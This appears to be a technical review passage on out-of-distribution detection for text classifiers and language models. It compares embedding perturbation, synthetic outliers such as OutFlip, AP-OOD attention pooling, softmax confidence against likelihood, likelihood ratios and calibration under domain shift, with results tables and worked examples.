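The alternative is to swap one word for another. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) adapts a method of adding protective noise to images so that it works on text, and points out two problems with swapping words. The choice of position and new word is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot optimise it. One swap can also ruin the meaning, as when "I love you" becomes "I the you", whereas people may not notice a small change to every pixel of an image.

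### Moving the embedding instead

A text classifier first turns its tokens into embeddings, which are continuous, so a developer could apply ODIN's step to them. Miyato and colleagues had already shown that small steps on embeddings can be useful in training. They moved the embeddings in the direction that changed the classifier's output most, then trained the classifier to give the same output as before the move. Its error rate on IMDB film reviews fell from 7.39% to 5.91%.

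Perturbing a word embedding usually produces a point that matches no word, as Miyato and colleagues and *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) note. A slightly altered image is still an image, but a text classifier never receives an embedding between two words in normal use. ODIN can still run on such a point because it needs only a score, not a readable sentence. But it worked on images because in-distribution images happened to have larger gradients, and this may not hold for points between words.

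One remedy is to convert the new point back into text. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes a method that finds the token with the nearest embedding. After a very small step, the nearest token will normally be the original one, so the text stays the same. A step long enough to reach another word can reverse the meaning, and with it the correct label in sentiment classification. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline model, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because both words fit into the same sentences.

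*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts the step to directions that lead towards existing words. This makes the change easier to interpret, and accuracy on sentiment, topic and grammatical-error tasks held steady or improved. But a short step towards a word still ends at a point that corresponds to no word. The 2023 survey also covers a method that encodes the whole text as one vector, moves that vector, and uses a generator to turn it back into text. This produces real text but requires training the generator, whereas ODIN's main attraction was that it needed no training.

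Step size is another difficulty, because embeddings lack the fixed range of pixel values. Miyato and colleagues had to rescale their embeddings to prevent the model from making the steps negligible by learning very large embeddings. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, ran ODIN as a comparison method on BERT and its later variant RoBERTa, with step sizes from 0.001 to 1.0. Liang and colleagues had searched only between 0 and 0.004. Kim and colleagues reported ODIN's best setting on each test pair, which favors ODIN, since a developer with no OOD examples could not choose the step size that way.

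### Artificial outliers from images

Lang and colleagues argue that the discreteness of text gives it an advantage over images when researchers make pseudo-OOD examples to train a detector.

Adding noise to pixels has had limited success because, as Lang and colleagues explain, it is hard to alter an image's pixels and keep it realistic. A noisy picture of a dog looks like a bad photograph of a dog, but the detector needs to be trained on pictures that look like something else, such as a wolf.

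Image researchers have therefore created outliers in feature space, among the network's internal vectors. Virtual outlier synthesis, one of the methods that Lang and colleagues review, samples points that are unlikely given where the ID features lie. Creating outliers in feature space transfers well to text. In 2021, for example, Zhan and colleagues made them by blending the vectors of ID texts from different classes. Such outliers depend heavily on the encoder that produces the vectors, a drawback that *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) notes in an earlier method of this kind.

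### Artificial outliers from text

For text, researchers can edit the words themselves. The crudest method is random replacement. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) picks positions in a sequence at random and substitutes a different character at each, in imitation of genetic mutation. Changing 10% to 20% of the positions worked well in most of its experiments, where the altered sequences served to train a second, "background" model. In a ten-word sentence, that rate would mean changing one or two words. (Shuffling the words is another cheap option.)

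Random edits often miss the word that determines a text's class. Removing "please" from "please show my balance" leaves an ordinary balance enquiry, and labelling it OOD would train the detector on a false label. Kim and colleagues therefore choose words by their attention scores, which indicate how strongly each token influences the embedding of the whole text. They mask tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the text's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class exceeds the largest one found among the real training examples. The result should lie just outside the training data, where outliers are most useful for training. During training they replace the masks with random words, so that the model sees more varied outliers.

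OutFlip uses gradients to choose the replacement. It builds on HotFlip, an adversarial attack that estimates how much the classifier's loss $L$ would change if word $b$ replaced word $a$ at position $i$:

$$
\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}
$$

Gradients are therefore still useful for text. They cannot make a word move slightly, but they can rank the possible swaps. HotFlip looks for a word of similar meaning that greatly increases the loss. Choi and colleagues reverse both conditions, because they want a sentence that no longer belongs to its class but still fools the classifier:

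1. Find the word whose removal most reduces the logit of the correct intent.
2. Skip the sentence unless that word is among the five most frequent key words for its intent.
3. Take the 1% of the vocabulary that would raise the loss least, and discard any word too similar in meaning to the original.
4. Pick one of the remaining words at random and make the swap.
5. Keep the new sentence only if the classifier still assigns it to the old intent.

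Steps 2 and 5 are meant to keep out sentences that still belong to a supported intent. Choi and colleagues checked 200 results for a dataset of flight enquiries by hand and found that 186 were truly OOD. In 12 of the 14 failures, the method had picked the wrong key words. "Denver", for instance, occurs in 797 of the 4,334 flight requests but doesn't indicate what the customer wants. In another failure, replacing "fare" with "airplane" in a request for the cheapest round trip from Orlando to Kansas City turned a question about fares into one about flights, which was also a supported intent. The last filter should have caught this, but the classifier wrongly labelled the new sentence as a fare enquiry.

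The effect on detection was large in some tests. Choi and colleagues trained on a quarter of the intents in SNIPS, a set of seven voice-assistant intents, and treated the rest as unknown. Adding OutFlip's sentences raised the macro F1 of a small convolutional network with MSP from 34 to 78. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results.

Much of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline. A quarter of the seven intents leaves about two known classes, and Choi and colleagues set MSP to reject inputs whose top probability was below 50%. With two classes, the top probability cannot fall below 50%, so the baseline could not reject anything. A fairer comparison is with a detector that pushes the known classes apart in training and then flags isolated points as unknown. With the same kind of network, its score rose from 62 to 81, still a large improvement.

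The sentences also helped BERT, which was not used to make them. With three quarters of the SNIPS intents known, its score rose from 70 to 87, but on the flight enquiries it stayed at about 72.5.

On a Korean dataset with three quarters of the intents known, OutFlip lowered the scores of all six detectors by 2 to 5 points. Choi and colleagues blame the poor quality of the Korean word vectors, which OutFlip uses to judge which words are too similar. Accuracy on a set of word analogies was 51% with the Korean vectors, against 83% with the English ones. But with the same Korean vectors, OutFlip improved all six detectors when only a quarter of the intents were known, so the vectors can't be the whole explanation.

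These results give fair support to Lang and colleagues' argument, including their condition that the edits be filtered carefully. Changing a single word can change a sentence's class while leaving the rest intact, which causes problems for ODIN but is useful for making near-OOD examples. The sentences need not be fluent, although Choi and colleagues think fluent ones would be more useful to developers looking for new intents. *PnPOOD* (2021) instead uses natural language generation to produce OOD text for intent classifiers.

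Text's advantage over images may not last. Lang and colleagues also mention a 2023 method that uses diffusion models to create photorealistic outlier images, which avoids the problem with pixel noise.

### From many tokens to one score

Texts also vary in length, and researchers cannot simply resize them as they do photographs, but a detector still has to return a single number for each text. In the datasets that Miyato and colleagues used, IMDB film reviews averaged 239 words and ran to 2,506, while Rotten Tomatoes reviews averaged 20.

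*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al.) found that the total probability a language model assigns to a text is highly sensitive to the text's length, so it used perplexity, which averages over the tokens. Distance-based detectors have a similar problem because they have to reduce many token vectors to one, either by picking a single token's vector or by averaging them.

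In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) tried to use more of the information inside BERT. They described the overall shape of the connections in its attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other. This worked better than the marker token's embedding for texts from a very different domain, but worked poorly for texts from the same or a similar domain.

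### AP-OOD

Hofmann and colleagues chose to improve the average itself. Their method, AP-OOD, first rewrites the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions $w_j$ in the space of embeddings:

$$
d^2 = \sum_j \left(w_j^{\top}\bar{z} - w_j^{\top}\mu\right)^2
$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average of the text's token embeddings, and $\mu$ is the average over the training texts. AP-OOD replaces both with weighted averages, and the weights are different for each direction. For a text with token embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the weighted average for direction $w$ is

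$$
\bar{z} = \sum_{s=1}^{n} a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{\top} z_s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, w^{\top} z_r}}
$$

This is attention pooling, which gives more weight to tokens that point in the direction $w$. The constant $\beta$ controls how much more, and $\beta = 0$ gives the plain average.

Attention pooling can separate the two texts from the previous section whose embeddings both averaged to $(0,0)$. Take $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The ID text has tokens $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, whose dot products with $w$ are 2 and −2. Their attention weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled value along $w$ is $0.982 \times 2 - 0.018 \times 2 = 1.93$. The OOD text has tokens $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose dot products with $w$ are both 0, so its pooled value is 0. If all the training texts look like the ID text, their pooled value is also 1.93, and the squared distance from it is 0 for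 the ID text and 3.7 for the OOD text.

AP-OOD learns the directions from ID texts and leaves the language model unchanged. Training makes the distances for ID texts small, and a penalty keeps the directions from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero.

The table gives FPR95 by source for three detectors that use embeddings of the input text to the model that summarises BBC articles (from the XSUM dataset). Deep SVDD, the best of the earlier methods here, learns to map the training data into a small sphere.

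| OOD texts | Mahalanobis distance on the average | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 64.0% | 36.1% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 27.8% | 4.7% |

Nearly all of AP-OOD's improvement over Deep SVDD comes from the two news datasets. Reddit posts and dialogues are so unlike BBC articles that the plain average already detected them.

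Hofmann and colleagues also ran a test that varied only $\beta$. Average FPR95 was 58.6% with $\beta = 0$ and 4.0% with $\beta = 0.25$, which is strong evidence that the weighting matters. But this comparison somewhat exaggerates how much averaging hurts performance, because ordinary Mahalanobis distance also uses the plain average and reached 39.7%. The version with $\beta = 0$ had fewer directions than the full formula, which may be why it did worse.

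On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD gained only about 7 points, and the best competing method was perplexity. Results varied widely among the eight OOD datasets. AP-OOD wrongly accepted 26% of the texts about information technology but 94% of those from a 2014 news test set, close to the 95% that random guessing would accept. It accepted 80% of passages from the Koran, whereas a detector based on the uncertainty of the model's output accepted only 55%.

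Hofmann and colleagues suggest that output-based scores do relatively well on translation because the source sentence leaves little choice of wording, so if the model is uncertain, the input is probably unfamiliar. A summary can take many equally good forms, so uncertainty may not indicate an unfamiliar input. This explains why perplexity is competitive on translation, but not why every method did so badly on it.

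These tests provide limited evidence about text classifiers, for two reasons. AP-OOD learned only from ID texts in these experiments, but Hofmann and colleagues used a separate collection of outlier texts to choose $\beta$ and other settings, and a developer would need such a collection too. More importantly, they did not test any text classifier. Besides summarisation and translation, they tested a small general language model, where average FPR95 fell from 59% to 56%, and a classifier of machine sounds, where it fell from 36% with MSP to 22%. The sound result suggests that attention pooling can help a classifier, but fine-tuning on text labels may change token embeddings in ways that make a plain average of them work better or worse.

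### Conversations and generated text

Image classifiers usually process one picture at a time, but the meaning of a message in a conversation may depend on earlier messages. For example, "The second one" makes sense after a list of flights but not on its own. Lang and colleagues argue that detectors for such data need to consider earlier turns. Their example is STAR, a dialogue dataset whose OOD labels include "ambiguous" as well as "out of scope".

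A detector for a model that generates text can check either the input or the output. Some failures are easy to recognise in the output. Hofmann and colleagues cite a summariser trained on BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Checking the input is faster because a text can be rejected before the model generates anything. For a batch of 32 texts, AP-OOD took about 7 milliseconds, while generating the summaries took 35 seconds. Input embeddings also gave more accurate detection on summarisation, with an average FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 16.3% for output embeddings. On translation, output embeddings were slightly better, at 70% compared with 75%.

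## What classifier confidence and language-model likelihood can detect in text

A developer can judge how familiar a text is from the classifier's confidence, usually its maximum softmax probability (MSP), or from the text's likelihood, the probability a language model assigns to it. The two scores respond to different kinds of change. Arora, Huang and He explained why this should be so in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* and tested their explanation on 14 pairs of datasets.

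### Semantic and background features

Their framework describes a text $x$ by its semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, such as "beautifully" in a film review, and its background features $\phi_b(x)$, such as "movie". The framework assumes that the two sets are independent of each other and that background features are equally common in every class $y$:

$$
p(x) = p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_b(x)\mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))
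$$

A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the text. By Bayes' rule,

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(y\mid x) &\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)\\
&= p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)\,p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)\\
&\propto p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\,p(y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The background term drops out in the last line because it has the same value for every class. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore does not depend on background features. The likelihood $p(x)$ contains both factors, so it changes when either kind of feature does.

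Besides the two stated assumptions, the second line requires the two kinds of feature to be independent within each class. Real text often violates this condition. For example, "predictable" is negative in a review of a thriller but positive in a review of a car's brakes, so a word's sentiment depends partly on the domain. Arora and colleagues call the split a simplification, and it applies to true probabilities, which a trained classifier only approximates.

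### A book review in a film-review classifier

Suppose a film-review classifier assigns a favourable review logits of 4 for "favourable" and 0 for "unfavourable". The MSP is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98.2%. A book review with the same words of praise gets the same logits if the classifier relies only on those words, so its MSP is also 98.2% and the detector cannot distinguish the two reviews.

A language model fine-tuned on film reviews assigns a lower likelihood to book reviews, because words like "chapter" and "author" are less common in film reviews. Suppose its average log-probability per token falls from −3 for a film review to −5 for a book review. Perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability, then rises from about 20 to about 148.

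Arora and colleagues call their score perplexity (PPL) but print it without the minus sign:

$$
s_{\text{PPL}}(x) = \exp\left\{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{LM}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})\right\}
$$

This is the reciprocal of the usual perplexity, and it equals 0.050 for the film review and 0.007 for the book review. A low value indicates OOD, as it does with MSP. Anyone who computes perplexity with standard software needs to reverse the comparison, because a high perplexity indicates OOD.

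Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens $T$ is essential. The undivided total gave an AUROC close to 0 with full-length IMDB film reviews as ID data and short SST-2 extracts as OOD data. A 200-token review at −3 per token totals −600, while a 20-token extract at −5 per token totals only −100, so the extract looks much more likely.

### Why softmax confidence misleads

Another weakness of MSP, for images as well as text, is that softmax uses the exponential function, so a modest gap between logits gives one class nearly all the probability. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98.2% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. Their part-of-speech tagger, trained on newspaper articles, averaged 93% on words from blog posts.

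A classifier's average confidence on OOD inputs is a poor guide to how well they can be detected, because detection only requires ID inputs to score higher. The digit classifier averaged 92% confidence on printed letters and the newsgroup classifier only 65% on unseen subjects, yet MSP detected the letters better.

In extreme cases even the ranking fails. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora et al., 2019) tested an intent classifier on ROSTD, which contains about 4,600 requests that people wrote to be OOD. An MSP threshold that caught 95% of these requests also rejected every supported request. Temperature scaling with $T=1000$ reduced the share of supported requests rejected to 60%. Many of the OOD requests had probably received a top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounded it to 1, so no threshold could separate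 them from the supported requests.

A different summary of the same class probabilities worked much better. It flags a request if the predicted probabilities are close to the class frequencies in the training data, on the assumption that a classifier will predict roughly those frequencies when it has little evidence. The false-alarm rate was 21%, and AUROC rose from 71% with MSP to 96%. A poor result for MSP therefore doesn't prove that the classifier's output is useless, which matters when comparing confidence with likelihood.

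### A simulation with known probabilities

Arora and colleagues first checked their reasoning on artificial data, where they could calculate $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(x)$ exactly. They drew ID examples from two Gaussian distributions over 200 features, one for each class. The means of the two distributions differed along the semantic features but not along the background features.

For semantic shift, they used 40 semantic and 160 background features and varied how many semantic features the ID and OOD data shared. Both scores performed at chance with complete overlap and almost perfectly with none. In between, confidence generally did better. A likely reason is that the density also includes random variation in the 160 background features, which has nothing to do with the shift. (The paper says that a larger $r$ means a stronger shift, but it defines $r$ as the overlap, so the shift is actually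 strongest at $r=0$.)

For background shift, the simulation moved both clouds along the background features. Density detected the shift better as it grew, but confidence did not, because the ideal classifier gives those features zero weight. The simulation confirms the derivation, but it can't show whether real text behaves this way, because the artificial data were built to satisfy the derivation's assumptions.

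### Fourteen pairs of datasets

For the tests on real text, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa (110 million parameters) as the classifier and GPT-2 (117 million) as the language model.

Only two of the 14 pairs involve semantic shift. In the first, the ID data were the five most frequent categories of HuffPost news, and the OOD data were the other 36 categories. MSP had an AUROC of 78.9%, against 60.2% for likelihood. In the second, the ID data were four of the 14 classes in DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia descriptions. MSP had an AUROC of 88.8%, against 75.4% for likelihood.

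The other 12 pairs mainly involve background shift. SST-2, IMDB and Yelp contain favourable and unfavourable reviews, of films in the first two and of businesses in Yelp. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table lists the pairs by how much the classifier's accuracy changed on the OOD data, in percentage points.

| ID data | OOD data | Change in accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, likelihood |
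|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RTE | −22.6 | 78.7% | 94.6% |
| SNLI | MNLI | −12.2 | 75.6% | 96.7% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | −9.3 | 85.9% | 98.9% |
| MNLI | RTE | −8.3 | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | −6.3 | 82.6% | 96.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | −5.0 | 61.8% | 86.6% |
| MNLI | SNLI | −4.4 | 56.1% | 75.7% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | −1.8 | 66.2% | 97.9% |
| IMDB | Yelp | −0.1 | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | +0.6 | 57.5% | 98.7% |
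| RTE | MNLI | +2.2 | 55.5% | 81.4% |
| RTE | SNLI | +6.9 | 45.1% | 81.2% |

Likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 pairs, often by a wide margin. This is strong support for the claim about background shift. (Later comparisons tried other detectors on some of the same review datasets.)

The evidence on semantic shift is weaker, because it comes from two ID/OOD pairs, and for one of them the better detector depends on the measure. On DBPedia, likelihood had the lower false-alarm rate when both detectors had to catch 95% of the OOD texts, but MSP had the higher AUROC. Arora and colleagues also moved news categories from ID to OOD in groups of ten, starting with 40 ID categories. MSP improved as more categories became OOD, as they had predicted.

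The news categories may be especially hard for a language model. To estimate the best possible result, Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from both ID and OOD texts. Even with the OOD examples, it reached only 72.0% on the news data, less than MSP, so vocabulary is of limited help in telling these categories apart.

On background shift, the difference between classifiers and language models was smaller for larger models. With IMDB as ID data and Yelp as OOD data, a RoBERTa classifier with 355 million parameters had a much higher AUROC than a smaller one, close to that of a language model of similar size. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger classifier had learned some background features. If so, the derivation describes a tendency of trained classifiers that may be weaker in larger ones.

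### When the classifier still gets the answer right

In the table, MSP also seems to work better when the classifier loses more accuracy. In the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, MSP's AUROC was between 75% and 86%. In the other seven, it was between 45% and 68%.

This is expected of a good classifier. If it is right 94% of the time on both film reviews and business reviews, and its confidence matches its accuracy, its average confidence is 94% on both. MSP can then barely separate them, and AUROC is near 50%. The RTE classifier was more accurate on SNLI than on its own test data, and its AUROC fell below 50%, meaning the OOD texts tended to get higher confidence.

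MNLI's own genres, which include fiction, government documents and telephone conversations, gave similar results. Arora and colleagues trained on one genre at a time and tested on four others. Likelihood did better than MSP on all 20 pairs, with an AUROC between 61% and 93%, compared with 45% to 59% for MSP.

These results support the common view that a detector should ignore background shift. Lang and colleagues treat it as a generalisation problem. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the classifier may be better than detecting the shift, except in uses such as healthcare, where a wrong answer does more harm than an abstention.

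Nobody knows in advance whether a classifier will stay accurate on unfamiliar texts. The SNLI classifier lost 22.6 points of accuracy on RTE, and MSP still failed to flag many of those texts. A developer could use likelihood to notice when many unfamiliar texts start to arrive in a stream of messages, then label a sample and check the accuracy before deciding whether to reject any.

### Where both scores fail

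Arora and colleagues also used challenge sets, which researchers design to expose a classifier's weaknesses. The ID data were IMDB for the first row below and MNLI for the rest.

| Challenge set | What is different | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IMDB | Small edits that reverse the sentiment | 63.7% | 53.5% |
| HANS | Template sentences that share words without one following from the other | 55.0% | 98.3% |
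| Negation | "and false is not true" added | 60.5% | 44.5% |
| Word Overlap | "and true is true" added | 61.7% | 42.4% |
| Spelling Errors | A misspelt word | 57.7% | 43.9% |
| Length Mismatch | "and true is true" added five times | 51.6% | 19.6% |
| Numerical Reasoning | Sentences that require reasoning about quantities | 75.8% | 27.5% |
| Antonym | A word replaced by its opposite | 55.3% | 4.5% |

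MSP fails on HANS because the classifier remains confident on sentence pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. In the training data, when two sentences share most of their words, one often follows from the other, so a classifier can learn to rely on the overlap. Likelihood works well on HANS because the template sentences are unusual.

Likelihood is worst at detecting repetitive text. After "and true is true" has appeared twice, a language model can easily predict the remaining repeats. Suppose a 30-token example has an average log-likelihood of −3 per token, for a total of −90. Appending the phrase five times adds 20 tokens. If the first four have log-likelihoods of −4 each and the other 16 have −0.1 each, the new total is −107.6, and the average rises to −2.15. Perplexity falls from 20 to 8.6, so the padded text looks more familiar than the original.

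Antonym examples have the same problem, because the second sentence repeats most of the first. The AUROC of 4.5% means that the OOD example was scored as more familiar than the ID one in over 95% of random pairs. Reversing the score would solve this case but ruin detection on HANS.

These changes are not hard to detect in principle, since the word-count classifier trained on OOD examples reached at least 97% on every set except the edited film reviews, where it reached 77.5%. A developer who expects a particular kind of unusual input may therefore do better by training a classifier on a few examples of it than by using either general score.

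### How averaging hides important words

Small changes are hard to detect with perplexity because it averages over the whole text. If one token in a 50-token text has a log-probability of −12 instead of −3, the average falls only from −3 to −3.18, and perplexity rises from 20 to 24. Normal variation between texts can easily be larger. Yet a single word can reverse the sentiment of a review or turn a supported request into an unsupported one.

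*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can miss errors in a broad class of transformer language models that copy strings of 0s and 1s and always output the most likely symbol. If such a model can copy every beginning of some infinite string correctly and confidently, then for any sufficiently long beginning there is another string, different in a single bit, that the model copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. Perplexity averages over the whole string, so the large error on that bit barely changes it when the model predicts all the other bits well.

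They also trained a model to decide whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of 1s. Across saved versions of the model, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy on strings of the lengths used in training, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. Veličković and colleagues were studying how to choose between models, not OOD detection, but their result is a good reason not to treat low perplexity on unfamiliar text as a sign that a model will be accurate on it.

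### Image models have the same problem with likelihood

Likelihood can fail to detect out-of-distribution images even when the difference is obvious to a person. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average negative base-2 log-probability per colour value, so lower means more likely.

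New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per colour value and the house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values in a picture, this difference adds up to about 3,300 bits in favour of the OOD data. The OOD data also received higher likelihood when clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) were the ID data and handwritten digits the OOD data, and with two other types of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 pictures.

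One explanation is that the most likely inputs need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with an average log-probability of −0.11 per toss. But this sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Typical sequences contain about ten tails and average −0.33 per toss. A detector that accepts any input with a high likelihood would accept the all-heads sequence.

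*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes testing whether the likelihood is typical of ID data, so that an unusually high value can also count as a warning. The test detected several of the OOD image sets on which plain likelihood had failed. A similar test would probably detect the Antonym examples, whose likelihoods are mostly higher than those of ID texts. It would help little with the Negation or Spelling Errors sets, where the AUROC of about 44% suggests that ID and OOD likelihoods largely overlap.

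### Likelihood ratios

Another explanation, from Ren, Liu and colleagues in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is that common background patterns dominate the likelihood. Pictures of digits have more black pixels than pictures of clothing, and black pixels are easy to predict. An image's share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood. Their main application was bacterial DNA, where the share of the letters G and C had a similar effect.

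The remedy is to compare two models. The main model $p_\theta$ learns from the ID data, and the background model $p_{\theta_0}$ learns from the same data after random changes have destroyed much of its meaning. The score is

$$
\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)
$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels out and only the semantic part remains. With invented numbers for a banking assistant, the calculation might look like this:

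| Message | Main model | Background model | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kindly furnish my balance" (ID) | −15.5 | −19.0 | +3.5 |
| "please show my horoscope" (OOD) | −11.5 | −10.5 | −1.0 |

The ID message has the lower likelihood under the main model because its wording is unusual. But "kindly" and "furnish" are equally unlikely under the background model, so they cancel in the ratio. "Balance" is much more likely under the main model than under the background model, which gives the ID message the higher ratio.

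The method improved AUROC much more on images than on bacterial DNA. It rose from 9% to 99% with clothing as ID data and digits as OOD data, and from about 10% to 93% with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. On bacterial DNA it rose from 63% to 76%. Ren and colleagues tuned the method on a separate set of OOD data for these results. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the method is difficult to use in practice because it has two settings to choose and needs both models to capture the background equally well.

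Gangal and colleagues adapted the likelihood ratio to text. They trained the background model on sentences in which each word had a 50% chance of being replaced. They tried drawing the replacements uniformly from the whole vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, and in proportion to the square root of word frequency. They also tried a generative classifier, which learns the probability of a text within each class, $p(x\mid y)$, and sums over the classes to get $p(x)=\sum_y p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$.

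In the table, a false alarm is a supported request that the detector rejects when it is set to catch 95% of OOD requests. For SNIPS, the OOD requests came from intents left out of training.

| Score | ROSTD, AUROC | ROSTD, false alarms | SNIPS, AUROC | SNIPS, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 100% | 93.5% | 16.7% |
| Likelihood | 95.4% | 18.9% | 81.7% | 54.6% |
| Ratio, equal probability | 94.7% | 36.7% | 90.0% | 44.6% |
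| Ratio, word frequency | 93.6% | 42.2% | 94.0% | 27.0% |
| Ratio, square root | 96.4% | 20.1% | 92.7% | 35.2% |
| Generative classifier | 97.4% | 10.9% | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Generative classifier with square-root ratio | 98.2% | 7.4% | 94.2% | 22.2% |

The likelihood ratio helped a lot on SNIPS. On ROSTD, however, two of its three versions did worse than the ordinary language model's likelihood, and the third raised AUROC by one point while slightly increasing false alarms. The ROSTD results do not support Gangal and colleagues' claim that the ratio always beats plain likelihood.

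The framework of semantic and background features suggests a reason for the difference. The OOD requests in SNIPS come from the same collection as the ID requests, so they probably share much of their background, and removing it helps. Different people wrote the OOD requests in ROSTD, so the background may help to identify them. If so, the ratio discards useful information. A method designed to ignore background may therefore be a poor choice for detecting a change of domain or style.

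A similar trade-off appears in detecting AI-generated text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) traces false accusations against human writers to detectors that use likelihood without dividing by a background term. Restoring the term reduced the AUROC for wrongly flagging informal human writing from 78% to 51%, roughly chance, but made the detectors worse at recognising text from other AI generators.

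The background model can also be a pretrained large language model, with a fine-tuned copy as the main model. The pretrained model's perplexity alone measures how familiar a text is compared with the pretraining data. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), the perplexities that the language model OLMo gave to statements correlated strongly with how often their word sequences appeared in its pretraining corpus. This comparison is useful for studying the language model but wrong for a banking assistant, because a question about football results is ordinary on the web and still OOD for the assistant.

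### Calibration under shift

Arora and colleagues call MSP a "calibration method", although computing MSP doesn't calibrate anything. Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers usually measure it by expected calibration error (ECE), for which they sort $n$ predictions into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|
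$$

If a classifier is about 90% confident on a group of messages and gets 70% of them right, that group has a calibration error of 0.20. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these errors over all groups, weighted by group size.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection. If a calibrated classifier stays equally accurate under background shift, its average confidence also stays the same, so maximum softmax probability (MSP) cannot detect the change. When a text belongs to an unseen class, every label the classifier can assign is wrong, so the correct confidence would be zero. Softmax cannot produce a confidence of zero, because the top class of $K$ always has a probability of at least $1/K$.

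Calibration often deteriorates when the data change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research in which calibration worsened even where accuracy partly held up, though larger models tended to do better. Recent evidence on text includes tests of decision models, which became available in autumn 2026. These models receive a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, 2026).

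Capitalization alone can make a model's probabilities less reliable. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that putting texts in upper case lowered one decision model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised a version of expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text reduced ECE on the upper-case text to 0.169, while one fitted on upper-case text reduced it to 0.116. The first correction still helped, but it achieved only 63% of the second's improvement.

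Fine-tuned classifiers are also less well calibrated outside their training domain. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), classifiers built on the Qwen3 language models had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.04 on ID data and 0.08 to 0.17 on other domains, after fine-tuning and temperature scaling. ECE needs to be read together with accuracy, because a model can be fairly well calibrated and still usually wrong. On banking requests, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.11 at 19% accuracy, while the larger model had an ECE of 0.13 at 56% accuracy. The smaller model's probabilities roughly matched its low accuracy, but its labels were of little use.

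Labelled examples from the new domain can correct much of this miscalibration. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.006 and 0.048 after fitting a new temperature for each domain, which takes a few hundred labelled texts. This is practical for a company that moves its classifier to a new market, but it doesn't help with a single unexpected message, for which nobody has labelled examples.

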